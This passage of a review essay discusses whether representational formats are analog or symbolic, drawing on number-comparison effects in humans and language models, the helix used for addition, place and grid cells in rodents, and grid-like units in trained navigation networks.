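A symbolic code can also make errors depend on ratios. If a system rounds every number to two significant figures, it can't tell 1,010 from 1,040, or 101 from 104. But it can tell 98 from 99, which are only about 1% apart, so its sensitivity to relative differences drops sharply whenever a number gains a digit. We could avoid these drops by giving each step of, say, 5% its own symbol, but then the code begins to resemble the marks on a logarithmic scale.

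Noise can also enter before anything is stored. Suppose a farmer measures fields by pacing them, and her stride varies by about 10% from one field to the next. Her error is about 5 paces for a 50-pace field and 50 paces for a 500-pace field. If she writes the results as numerals and later compares two fields, her mistakes will depend on the ratio of their lengths. Someone who estimates how many dots are on a screen could make the same kind of mistakes without storing the estimates in an analog format.

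This objection doesn't work for written digits, because people read a 7 without error. The distance effect is therefore better evidence than Weber's law in one respect, even though it is easier to mimic. Beck can also point out that Weber's law holds for many senses, so one explanation for all of them is more plausible than a separate source of proportional noise for each.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not establish an analog format in every sense. Lee and colleagues count a population map as symbolic if a stipulated list assigns its shades to population levels, even if those assignments happen to match an ordered map's shade for shade. Someone who slightly misread a shade would make the same small error with either map. Error patterns can therefore show that similar vehicles have similar contents, which would satisfy Maley, but they can't show which rule pairs the vehicles with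 their contents.

### Several formats for one location

Evidence of one format also doesn't rule out another. Yousif's *Redundancy and Reducibility in the Formats of Spatial Representations* reviews research on how people and other animals represent location, from low-level neural codes to high-level cognition. It discusses the possibility that the mind stores the same location in both Cartesian coordinates (how far across and how far up) and polar coordinates (how far from a centre and in which direction).

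Errors could help distinguish these formats. Suppose people remember a dot that was 10 centimetres to the right of a point and 10 centimetres above it. If they store its direction accurately but its distance poorly, their answers will fall along the diagonal, and their horizontal and vertical errors will be correlated. If they store the two Cartesian coordinates separately, those errors should be unrelated. The pattern of errors is more informative than an overall error rate because it shows which quantities pick up noise independently. A process that converted between coordinate systems before the noise entered could still mislead researchers, as the farmer's notebook could.

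If people use both formats, the error pattern may change with the task. Yousif argues that storing information in apparently redundant formats may make spatial behaviour more flexible. Psychologists have proposed something similar for numbers. In the triple-code model, people represent numbers as digits, words and analog magnitudes, and convert between them as needed. If the triple-code model is right, the distance effect shows which code people use to compare digits, not which codes they have.

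### The 2023 findings in language models

Language models have no neural circuits for quantity that evolved before language, but their training text contains many numbers. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the human effects in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation vectors for each pair of numbers from 1 to 9, written as digits or words. The models have no response times, so the researchers assumed that more similar vectors would take longer to tell apart.

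They then fitted simple curves to the averaged similarities and reported R², the share of the variation that a curve explains. Averaged over models and ways of writing numbers, R² was 0.95 for the distance effect, 0.65 for the size effect, and 0.79 for the ratio effect, in which comparisons get faster as the ratio between the numbers grows. The size effect was strong only for digits.

Averaging makes these figures look more impressive than they are. For the distance effect, the researchers averaged the 36 pairs into eight points, one for each distance. The same averaging gives an R² of 0.86 for the program that compares binary strings, although its step counts for individual pairs are irregular. For the size effect, they averaged all pairs that share the same smaller number. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is one apart,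 so an evenly spaced number line would also appear to show a size effect.

Shah and colleagues also placed the numbers on the line that best preserved their measured similarities, and compared their positions with a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.56. Evenly spaced numbers would have given 0.95, so the result is not evidence for compression. Nine was often too far from eight, which the researchers suggest may reflect its use in bargain prices.

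*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a test that is closer to the human one and uses GPT-3's confidence in its answers instead of similarities between vectors. The model's confidence generally rose with the distance between items when it compared sizes, such as those of animals, but not when it compared positions in an order. Adding the word "hundred" to the numbers also made it more confident of the right answer. This doesn't fit Weber's law, since 300 and 400 have the same ratio as 3 and 4.

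In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that the distance and ratio effects largely persisted when numbers appeared in sentences about different tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained on mathematical text, the size effect appeared in sentences such as "A number bigger than two is three" but not in their "lower than" counterparts. So this supposed sign of compression depends partly on what the model is doing with the number. The same vectors distinguished odd from even numbers along a direction almost at right angles (89 degrees) to the magnitude direction.

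### Compressed number lines

AlQuabeh and colleagues used a wider range of numbers, in groups around successive powers of ten. They gave models prompts that repeated several numbers, took the vector at the final equals sign, and projected it onto a line. They summarised the spacing with β, the factor by which the gap grows from one power of ten to the next. β is 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced, 1 if they are spaced logarithmically, and below 1 if they are even more compressed than that.

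When the line was the direction in which the vectors varied most, β was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B and 1.05 for Mistral 7B. When the researchers instead trained the projection to predict the numbers, β rose to 2.62, 4.65 and 14.87. For the same models, one method shows strong compression where the other shows much less, or none. Anyone who holds that structure fixes format must therefore specify which line counts.

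They also tested strings of random letters as long as the numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, these were also ordered by length, with compressed spacing (β of 0.53 and 0.60). A numeral's length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number, so a model that only registered length would seem to have a logarithmic number line. Numbers produced a clearer line than letters in every model, which suggests that length is only part of the explanation.

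Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in simple sentences and compared the distances between the models' vectors for them with the distances expected on an even scale and on a logarithmic scale. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic scale explained 83–88% of the variation and the even scale 14–32%. The logarithmic scale also fit better in all 16 later layers of Llama and Mistral, for durations and lengths as well as numbers. Magnitude explained 55–63% of the variation, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits.

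He then tested whether the models behaved accordingly. Llama was almost always right with plain digits, which left too few errors to study, so he asked questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, inside the human range, though the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral has the same kind of number line, but its estimated Weber fraction was 0.53, and its errors depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio.

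Even Llama's errors don't look much like those of a noisy logarithmic scale. Llama was right 75% of the time when one number was 5% larger than the other, and 89% of the time when one was three times as large. A noisy logarithmic scale with a threshold of 20% would be right about 57% of the time in the first case and almost 100% in the second. Llama may have made many of its mistakes in working out what an expression like "three dozen" means.

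A compressed scale doesn't by itself predict errors, either. Without noise, a later layer could distinguish 1,000 from 1,001 in a logarithmic code. When Cacioli shifted vectors along the magnitude direction in an early layer, the models' choices changed slightly, though about four times as much as when he shifted them in random directions. In the layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was barely larger than for random directions. Later layers might still use magnitude in a way that shifting along one direction doesn't reveal. Cacioli also cautions that many smooth, compressed codes would produce similar distances, so his result doesn't identify the format.

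*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found a similar gap with mixed notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Probes on seven open models picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1, a larger model, reached 94%, and its errors were most common when the numbers were close. In Mistral, a probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa, so the two notations may not share a single number line. Yuchi and colleagues didn't intervene on the vectors while the models answered, so it is unclear whether the models use the information the probes read.

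### A helix for addition

Addition gives a clearer case of use. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 81%, 77% and 98% of the sums right, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a number's vector is well described by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a line combined with one circle traces a helix.

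Suppose a model has to add 27 and 35. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 27 is at position 7 and 35 at position 5. Moving 5 steps forward from 7 leads to position 2, so the answer ends in 2. The line, or the circle that repeats every 100, gives the approximate size. Even if this estimate is off by up to 4, the answer must be 62, because no other number within 4 of the estimate ends in 2. A noisy line alone would often give 61 or 63.

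The researchers tested the helix by taking the first number's vector from one sum, patching it into a sum that began with a different number, and measuring how much the model's score for the original sum's answer rose. In GPT-J, the full vector raised the score by 8.3, a copy rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.2, and a fit with the same number of terms but no circles raised it by only 3.1. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

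The evidence has gaps. The helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the vectors on three other tasks, including division by 5, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum.

The helix is hard to classify as analog or symbolic. Each circle is analog, since distance around it mirrors distance between remainders. But 27 and 37 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10, just as they end in the same digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal digits and contrast it with a slide rule, which adds lengths. A process that reads only the circle that repeats every 10 could not tell 27 from 37 but could easily tell 27 from 32, the opposite of a distance effect. So a model can show a distance effect when researchers compare whole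 vectors, and still add with components that don't have one.

### Imagery tasks without images

Some signatures of an analog format depend on whether a system can do a task at all. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) asked people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, attach a J below it and say what the result looked like (an umbrella). Researchers have argued that people can solve such puzzles only with picture-like images. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 of these puzzles, 48 of them new, as text to 100 people and a range of language models.

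People averaged 2.85 out of 5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65, GPT-5 3.35 and OpenAI's o3-Pro 3.31, all significantly better than people. Most other models did worse than people, including all the open ones. GPT-5's average fell to 2.04 when the researchers restricted its reasoning to the minimum. When o3 had to generate and use a picture at each step, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77.

McCarty and Morales suggest that language alone may be sufficient for the task. The best evidence is that longer written reasoning helped and pictures didn't. But image generators are poor at combining shapes to order, so bad pictures could explain the drop in performance. Many of the models had also trained on images. And the written reasoning shows the steps a model went through but not the format it used for each one, since the activation vectors that produce each word might encode the shapes in a way that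 isn't sentence-like.

The result weakens the inference from success to format more than it informs us about models. If any system can solve these puzzles without picture-like images, solving them doesn't prove that a person uses such images. People with aphantasia, who report having no visual images, do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks and often say they use verbal strategies. Most people may plausibly still use images, but the evidence for this has to come from how they solve the puzzles, such as which ones they find hard, rather than from their scores.

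### Format or training text?

Shah and colleagues proposed that the human number line is latent in the statistics of language, so a learner could acquire it from text. Cacioli offers a reason the number line would be compressed. Suppose a system can distinguish only a limited number of levels and must use each equally often. If a number *n* appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*n*, the numbers from 10 to 99 together appear about as often as those from 100 to 999, so each range should get about the same number of levels, as on a logarithmic scale. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of whole numbers fell roughly as 1/*n*^0.77, which is close enough to 1/*n* for the argument.

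Frequency alone doesn't seem to produce the pattern. The vectors of 26 nouns that Cacioli matched to his numbers in frequency showed no similar gradient. But nearby numbers appear in similar contexts, in phrases such as "three or four", and training tends to give similar vectors to words with similar contexts. The grid of words that models form from a random walk may arise in a comparable way.

Training text and format can both explain a model's errors with numbers, because the text might cause the model to arrange numbers along a compressed line, which might then cause the errors. The two explanations conflict only if the model gets its answers some other way, such as by relying on how often a particular number appears with words like "large". People may likewise compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 partly because small numbers are much more common, so they have had more practice with them.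 But practice with written numbers can't explain why monkeys also show compressed responses to number.

Researchers could test the explanations in models by training two copies of a network, one on ordinary text and one on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones. If only the ordinary copy developed a compressed number line, the text would have caused it. To test whether the line causes the errors, they would also have to change the line inside a trained model and check that the errors change to match its new spacing.

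## Is the brain's navigation system a map by structure or by use?

Some cells in a rat's brain seem to form a two-dimensional map of the whole floor. The case for calling them a map is based on both their structure and how the rat uses them.

### Place cells and grid cells

A place cell fires mostly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) reported such cells in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*. They implanted fine wires in rats' hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that memory also depends on, and recorded 76 cells as the rats moved about on a platform. Eight of the cells fired only or mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. Different cells have different fields, so researchers who record enough of them can estimate where a rat is.

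Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. In *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) recorded them while rats ran around large enclosures. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a grid of equilateral triangles across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module share a spacing and orientation, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another.

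People have similar cells. Ekstrom and colleagues (2003) recorded from seven epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. As the patients drove a taxi around a town in a video game, some cells in the hippocampus fired at particular places. Jacobs and colleagues (2013) later found grid-like firing in patients exploring a virtual environment.

### A map with its places out of order

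Place cells that are neighbours in the hippocampus may have fields at opposite ends of a room. If the cells form a map, its structure must be in some relation among them other than physical position, and the usual candidate is how often they fire together.

Suppose a rat has four place cells, A to D, with fields at successive points along a corridor. In an hour, each pair with adjacent fields fires together 60 times, each pair with one field between them 20 times, and A and D twice. Someone who knew only these numbers could work out that the order is A, B, C, D or its reverse, but not which end was which, or whether the cells represented points in a corridor or notes on a scale. To know that, they would need further facts, such as where the rat is when each cell fires.

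Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani use place cells to illustrate their view that a format is a computational profile. Each cell is a vehicle whose possible values are bands of firing rates, and later processing treats all the rates within a band as the same. A cell firing at a high rate makes certain rates more likely in the cells to which it has strong connections, and has less influence on others. They call the result "a partially connected stochastic array".

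They think the label "map" is misleading because place cells aren't laid out like the places they represent, because chance plays a large part in their activity, and because the system isn't only about space. The lack of a spatial layout rules out a literal map, but the cells' co-firing still preserved the order of the corridor. Chance does make the system different from a printed map, but a map whose markers trembled would still be a map if they kept roughly the right arrangement.

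There is good evidence that the system isn't only about space. Aronov and colleagues (2017) trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick and let go at a target pitch. Some cells fired at particular pitches, and some of these were also place or grid cells. But people draw maps of things other than places, such as charts that arrange political parties from left to right. The pitch experiment therefore counts against calling the system spatial more than it counts against calling it map-like.

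### Planning a route before taking it

Shea counts the place-cell system as a structural representation because rats use co-firing to find their way. His evidence includes replay, in which place cells fire in the order of a route, usually within a fraction of a second, while the rat is resting.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) put rats in a two-metre square arena with 36 food wells. The rats alternated between searching for food and returning to a remembered well. Just before they set off for that well, their place cells often fired in a sequence that led from their current position towards it. These sequences predicted the rats' paths even when the combination of start and goal was new. Widloski and Foster (2022) then moved barriers around an arena between sessions, and the sequences soon went around the barriers in their new positions.

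These results show that the order of firing follows the layout of the arena, but they don't settle how the brain produces or uses it. In her review of Shea's book, Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, agrees that the sequences show that co-firing represents spatial relations. However, she describes three ways in which a rat might use place cells to plan a route:

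- It could keep a list of pairs of neighbouring places, join pairs into routes, label each route with a number for its length and choose the lowest.
- It could replay stretches of earlier journeys, join them where they meet, and choose the route with the shortest total duration.
- It could let activity spread from the cell for its current place to all the cells that have fired with it, and so on until the goal cell fires. It would then switch off each cell that has fewer than two active neighbours, and head for whichever nearby place was still active.

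Camp thinks only the spreading process is robustly map-like, because it works on all the cells at once instead of putting together separate routes. The other two processes could miss a route or copy one wrongly, but they would also give the rat a stable representation of each route. She concludes that Shea's case is "not yet conclusive".

The three processes should also lead to different mistakes. Suppose one route to the goal takes two steps, through A, and another takes four, through B, C and D. Activity reaches A and B after one step, and the goal and C after two. D is still silent, so C has only one active neighbour and switches off, and then B does too. The start and goal cells have to stay on regardless, so the rat heads for A. If the longer route went only through B and C, B and C would stay on, and the rat would have to choose between the routes at random. A rat that spread activity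 like this would confuse routes of any length that differ by one step, but not routes that differ by two. If Weber's law applied, a rat that compared durations would confuse 20 steps with 22 more easily than 2 with 3.

Interventions offer more direct evidence that rats use replay. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) electrically interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity during which most replay occurs. Rats on a W-shaped track became worse at choosing an arm based on where they had just been, but not at returning to the centre. The bursts therefore matter for some kinds of navigation. But interrupting a burst removes all its activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the order of firing matters.

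### What a doughnut has to do with a floor

Grid cells have a clearer structure. If the cells in a module have a spacing of 50 centimetres, the activity of the whole module repeats each time the rat walks 50 centimetres along one of the grid's axes. The module's state therefore depends only on where the rat is within one tile of the pattern, and walking off one edge of the tile is the same as walking in at the opposite edge. Joining the left and right edges of a flexible tile makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes the surface of a doughnut, which mathematicians call a torus.

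Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for a torus in recordings from six modules in three rats. In one module they recorded 149 grid cells at once, so each moment gave a list of 149 firing rates, or a point in a space with 149 dimensions. They reduced each list to the six dimensions that captured the most variation, then used a method that detects holes in a cloud of points. The method draws a ball around each point and lets the balls grow until they merge. If the points lie on a ring, the hole in the middle stays open for a long time, whereas gaps due to chance close quickly. A torus should give one connected piece, two kinds of loop (round the tube and round the central hole) and one enclosed cavity. They found all of these, and the loops and cavity lasted much longer than in shuffled data.

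Each cell fired mainly at one place on the torus. The cells kept their places when the rats moved from an open enclosure to a raised track, and when the rats slept. A sleeping rat is not tracking its position on a floor, so the shape probably comes mainly from the connections among the cells. In Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's terms, the shape is an outer constraint on which combinations of firing rates can occur. This is among the strongest evidence for structure in a brain.

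But the torus is not a copy of the floor, because a module's state repeats as the rat moves. As the rat walks along an axis, the state moves away from its starting point for 25 centimetres and then comes back, so a single module works like a ruler whose marks start again every 50 centimetres. Several modules together can remove the ambiguity. For example, if two modules have spacings of 30 and 40 centimetres along a line, the first is in the same state at 10 and 40 centimetres but the second is not, and their combined state repeats only every 120 centimetres. Language models that add numbers combine circles with different periods in a similar way.

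The torus also makes position easy to update, because the same movement of the rat shifts the state by the same amount wherever it starts, as a turn did on the heading circle. Gil and colleagues (2018) tested whether animals need grid cells for this, using genetically altered mice whose grid cells fired less regularly. The mice were worse at finding their way by keeping track of their own movements, although other cells that respond to space were largely normal. The result supports the view that animals use the grid pattern to track position, though a genetic change can affect more than that pattern.

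### Grids for imaginary birds

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, asked whether the brain uses a similar code for concepts. They showed people outlines of birds whose necks and legs varied in length, so that each bird was a point in a two-dimensional space. A bird whose neck and legs changed in a fixed ratio moved through this space in a straight line. In the scanner, people watched a bird change and then imagined the change continuing.

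Scanners can't pick out single grid cells in living people, but they may detect the combined activity of many. The axes of a triangular grid recur every 60 degrees, so if the grids in a region share an orientation, the region's activity may rise and fall six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle. The researchers found this sixfold pattern in the entorhinal cortex and several other regions, including part of the frontal lobe. They didn't find patterns with four, five, seven or eight peaks, which makes it less likely that the analysis would have shown a pattern for any number of peaks.

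The signal is still indirect, since it averages over a very large number of cells. If it comes from grid cells, it supports Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's prediction that a system with this profile would suit many tasks. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks the structure of the code determines what it represents, since the same sixfold pattern appears for movement across a floor and for changes in a bird's legs.

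### Has anyone observed a map in the brain?

Piccinini and Thompson (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory. Piccinini also holds in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that these are structural representations. Facchin (2024) replies in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that nobody has observed a structural representation in a brain.

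Facchin relies on a definition by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, which has four conditions. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, which for Facchin means that parts of the vehicle must match parts of the target one to one. This similarity must guide the animal's actions, so that the animal does better when the similarity is greater. The similarity must be able to guide action even when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip with a map of Tokyo. And the animal must be able to detect errors in the representation.

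Facchin first considers brain areas whose physical layout mirrors something, such as the touch area, where neighbouring cells mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body. Hartmann and colleagues (2016) connected infrared sensors on rats' heads to this area, either in an order that matched the body's layout or in one that did not. All the rats learned to tell the lights apart well, so Facchin concludes that the layout doesn't guide action. But the rats with the orderly connections learned faster. Facchin doubts that this difference matters, but anyone who uses format to explain why some tasks take less effort should think it does.

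He accepts that this argument doesn't apply to place cells, because changing which cells activate one another would change what the rat does. He objects instead that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they don't match places one to one. A map is still a map if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, but not if nearly all its dots are ambiguous in this way.

A defender could look for the match in combinations of cells. Suppose one cell fires at the door and the smell of lemon, and another fires at the door and the touch of a rough surface. Neither cell represents only the door, but the two together might. Facchin replies that different patterns across the same cells can't occur at the same moment, so they can't be parts of one vehicle the way dots on a map are. If they form only a set, they make up an abstract object, which can't be a working part of a brain.

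This requirement seems too strict for representations in general, since the words of a spoken sentence occur one after another and are still its parts. Facchin defends it on the grounds that his opponents explain the mind by mechanisms, and on their view the parts of a thing must exist at the same time as the whole. His argument is therefore strongest against people who hold that view. In an appendix he allows a weaker sense of "structural representation", on which a single state represents what it does because of its place in a set of states that mirrors some domain. Place cells could be structural in this sense, which is close to what Shea needs.

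Another reply is that a cell may have the function of representing only its preferred stimulus, even if other things also make it fire. Facchin objects that such functions would have to be fixed during a period of learning, and brains never stop learning. Place cells, for example, often change their firing fields when a rat enters a different room.

### Which activity is the vehicle?

In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace raises a problem that comes before any question about maps. To show that a vehicle is real and not a product of one instrument, researchers have to find it again at other times, in other brains and with other methods. This requires a standard for when two patterns of activity are the same, and neuroscience has no agreed one. In Mace's example of a neuron's spikes, the vehicle might be each spike, the sequence of spikes or the rate.

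The question of whether structure or use fixes a representation's format arises for place cells. As a rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell's firing rate rises and then falls. O'Keefe and Recce reported in 1993 that the cell also fires earlier in each successive cycle of a hippocampal rhythm that repeats about eight times a second. Both the rate and the timing carry information about the rat's position.

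The boundaries of a vehicle can also be unclear, as Mace argues about the brain's memory traces in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*. If researchers add a few neurons to the group they take to store a memory, they may have described the same vehicle better or picked out a different one. Similarly, Ziv and colleagues (2013) recorded place cells in mice over several weeks and found that only about 15–25% of the active cells were the same on any two days, although those cells kept their place fields and were enough to work out where the mouse was.

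One reply is that researchers should look for the same relation among cells, not the same cells. In Ziv's mice, the code for space stayed accurate while most of the cells in it changed, and Gardner and colleagues found a torus in three rats without matching any neuron in one rat to a neuron in another. Mace would probably classify this as coarse-graining, which means ignoring or averaging out differences between patterns until they count as the same. She thinks coarse-graining is good scientific practice but can't establish that the brain uses the resulting patterns to carry information. In the torus study, for example, the researchers chose how many dimensions to keep.

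Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, add that researchers usually identify vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with some feature of the world, so they need a guess about content first. The philosopher Frances Egan, who treats content as a gloss on a theory and not as part of it, accepts in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that researchers have to look for such a feature. Gardner and colleagues needed less of a guess than most, because their test for a torus used only the cells' firing, not the rat's position. But they had first selected the cells by where the rat was on the floor when they fired.

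## Do networks trained to navigate develop a map format?

Some artificial networks trained to keep track of their position have developed units that resemble grid cells. Neuroscientists can't easily switch off only a rat's grid cells, but researchers can switch off the grid-like units in a trained network and test whether it can still track its position.

### Training a network to track its position

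Path integration means working out where you are by adding up your own movements. Someone who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark is 5 metres from her starting point, and she can head straight back without seeing a landmark. A recurrent network, whose units receive their own activity from the previous step along with each new input, can do this by updating an estimate of its position at each step.

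In the usual set-up, a simulated animal wanders around a square arena about two metres wide. At each step the network receives the animal's velocity and has to output its position. The researchers choose how the position is encoded, which can be two coordinates or the activity of several hundred simulated place cells with fields spread across the arena. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce a loss, which measures the error in the output and usually includes a penalty on large weights or high activity.

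After training, the researchers make a rate map for each unit, which shows its average activity in each small patch of the arena. They slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two match at each shift, which gives a second map with peaks at the shifts where the pattern repeats. Then they rotate the second map and correlate it with the unrotated version. A triangular grid matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. A common version of the grid score is the average correlation at 60 and 120 degrees minus the average at 30, 90 and 150. A unit with correlations of 0.8 at the first two angles and −0.2 at the other three would score 1.0. A square grid matches itself at 90 degrees, so it would score below zero.

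### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to turn speed and direction into two position coordinates. Some units came to respond in regular grids, although nothing in the input was periodic. Others responded in stripes or near a wall. The grids appeared only when they added noise to the units and penalised high activity. The grids were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats' grid cells form triangular grids even in square enclosures.

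In the same year, *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino et al.) reported grid-like units in a much larger navigation agent. The evidence for these grids is weaker. Other researchers later argued that the patterns were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, whose blobs sometimes form a rough grid by chance.

### Why a grid might form

*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation that depends on the shape of the targets. Its simulated place cells respond in a bump surrounded by a shallow trough, the shape left after subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

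Any pattern across a floor is a sum of coarse and fine waves. The table gives the strength of three waves, measured along a line, in a narrow bump, in a bump twice as wide and half as high, and in the difference between them.

| Wave | Narrow bump | Wide bump | Narrow minus wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (frequency 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium (frequency 1) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Fine (frequency 2) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

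A plain bump consists mostly of long waves, but subtracting a wider bump removes these and leaves waves of medium length as the strongest. A network that can't reproduce its targets perfectly gets closest by mainly reproducing the strongest waves, so its units develop patterns with about the same spacing.

Waves with the same spacing can run in any direction, and the theory also explains why the grids combine waves in three directions. Two waves at right angles add up to a square grid with values from −2 to 2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular grid with values from −1.5 to 3. If activity can't fall below zero, as a firing rate can't, the square grid must be raised by 2 but the triangular grid by only 1.5. Sorscher and colleagues derive the preference for triangles from how sets of three waves interact. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic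 origins of grid cells*, they report that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative activity develop hexagonal grids and fit neural recordings better than hand-designed models do.

### The dispute over targets

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), argued that such results come from the researchers' choice of targets and not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, targets and other settings, concentrating on settings close to those that had already produced grids. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

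Most of the networks could path integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. Networks trained on coordinates or on simple bump-shaped place cells had none. Cueva and Wei had found grids in networks trained on coordinates, but they had used noise and a penalty on activity, which were not among the main settings that Schaeffer and colleagues varied.

The exact form of the trough also affected whether grids formed. Earlier papers described the targets as the difference between two bell-shaped curves of equal height, but their code first scaled each curve by its total across all the place cells, which changes the relative heights. Networks trained on the version in the papers did not form grids. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried many relative heights within the range where the theory allows grids. One run out of 1,086 did at least as well as the version in the code, and two more runs with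 that run's settings but different random starts did poorly.

Even the successful networks differed from brains. Each developed grids with only one spacing, which depended on the width of the bumps in the training targets, while a rat has several grid modules with different spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared. They concluded that researchers had in effect built the grids into the targets. They also concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these networks without already knowing about them.

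Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and don't emerge when it predicts none. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that trained networks almost never learn grid-like patterns unless researchers insert them separately.

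The reply is convincing about the failures with coordinates and plain bumps as targets, where the theory predicts no grids. It is less convincing about the 1,086 runs, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the settings for those runs from the range the theory allows. Both sides accept that the shape of the targets matters. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that sensitivity to settings isn't a decisive objection, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the trough in the targets a more serious problem, because a plain bump fits real place cells better.

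### When grid codes emerge

Dorrell and Whittington's review divides the models by what the code has to do and by how a later process reads it. It doesn't conclude that path integration is irrelevant. If the reading is linear, each later unit takes a weighted sum of the activities, so it can't respond to a particular combination of cells. The review also considers which codes are best when there are few neurons and their activity can't be negative.

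| What the code must do | Linear reading | Nonlinear reading |
|---|---|---|
| Represent position | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Represent position and support path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

If there are more neurons than positions to tell apart, place cells are best in all four cases. Grids therefore suit a system that must cover a large area with few cells and update its position easily. Within a module, as on the heading circle, the same update works wherever the animal starts. Models that only have to represent position can also produce hexagonal units, but these fall into two orientations 30 degrees apart. That split would disrupt the update, and nobody has observed it in animals.

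*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports that hexagonal grids depend on scaling the velocity input so that a short step in any direction moves the activation vector by an amount proportional to the step's length. According to *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), linking a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells is not enough to produce both.

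The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path integrates without grid cells, so learning to navigate doesn't guarantee them. Nor are they limited to networks that navigate, since *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. A hexagonal rate map shows only where a unit is active, so researchers have to interfere with the unit to find out what it does.

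### Units with the pattern but not the job

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a version of Sorscher's network with 4,096 recurrent units in three arenas that differed only in where each simulated place cell responded. They then disabled units by setting all their incoming connections to zero. Disabling the units with the highest grid scores did about as much damage as disabling units at random.

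Another group of 604 units mattered far more. Most of them responded in stripes across the floor. In all three arenas, their combined activity formed a torus, the doughnut shape that researchers have found in the activity of rats' grid cells. Disabling 200 of these units destroyed the torus and almost all of the network's ability to path integrate. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance. The combined activity of the units with the highest scores did not form a torus or any other simple shape.

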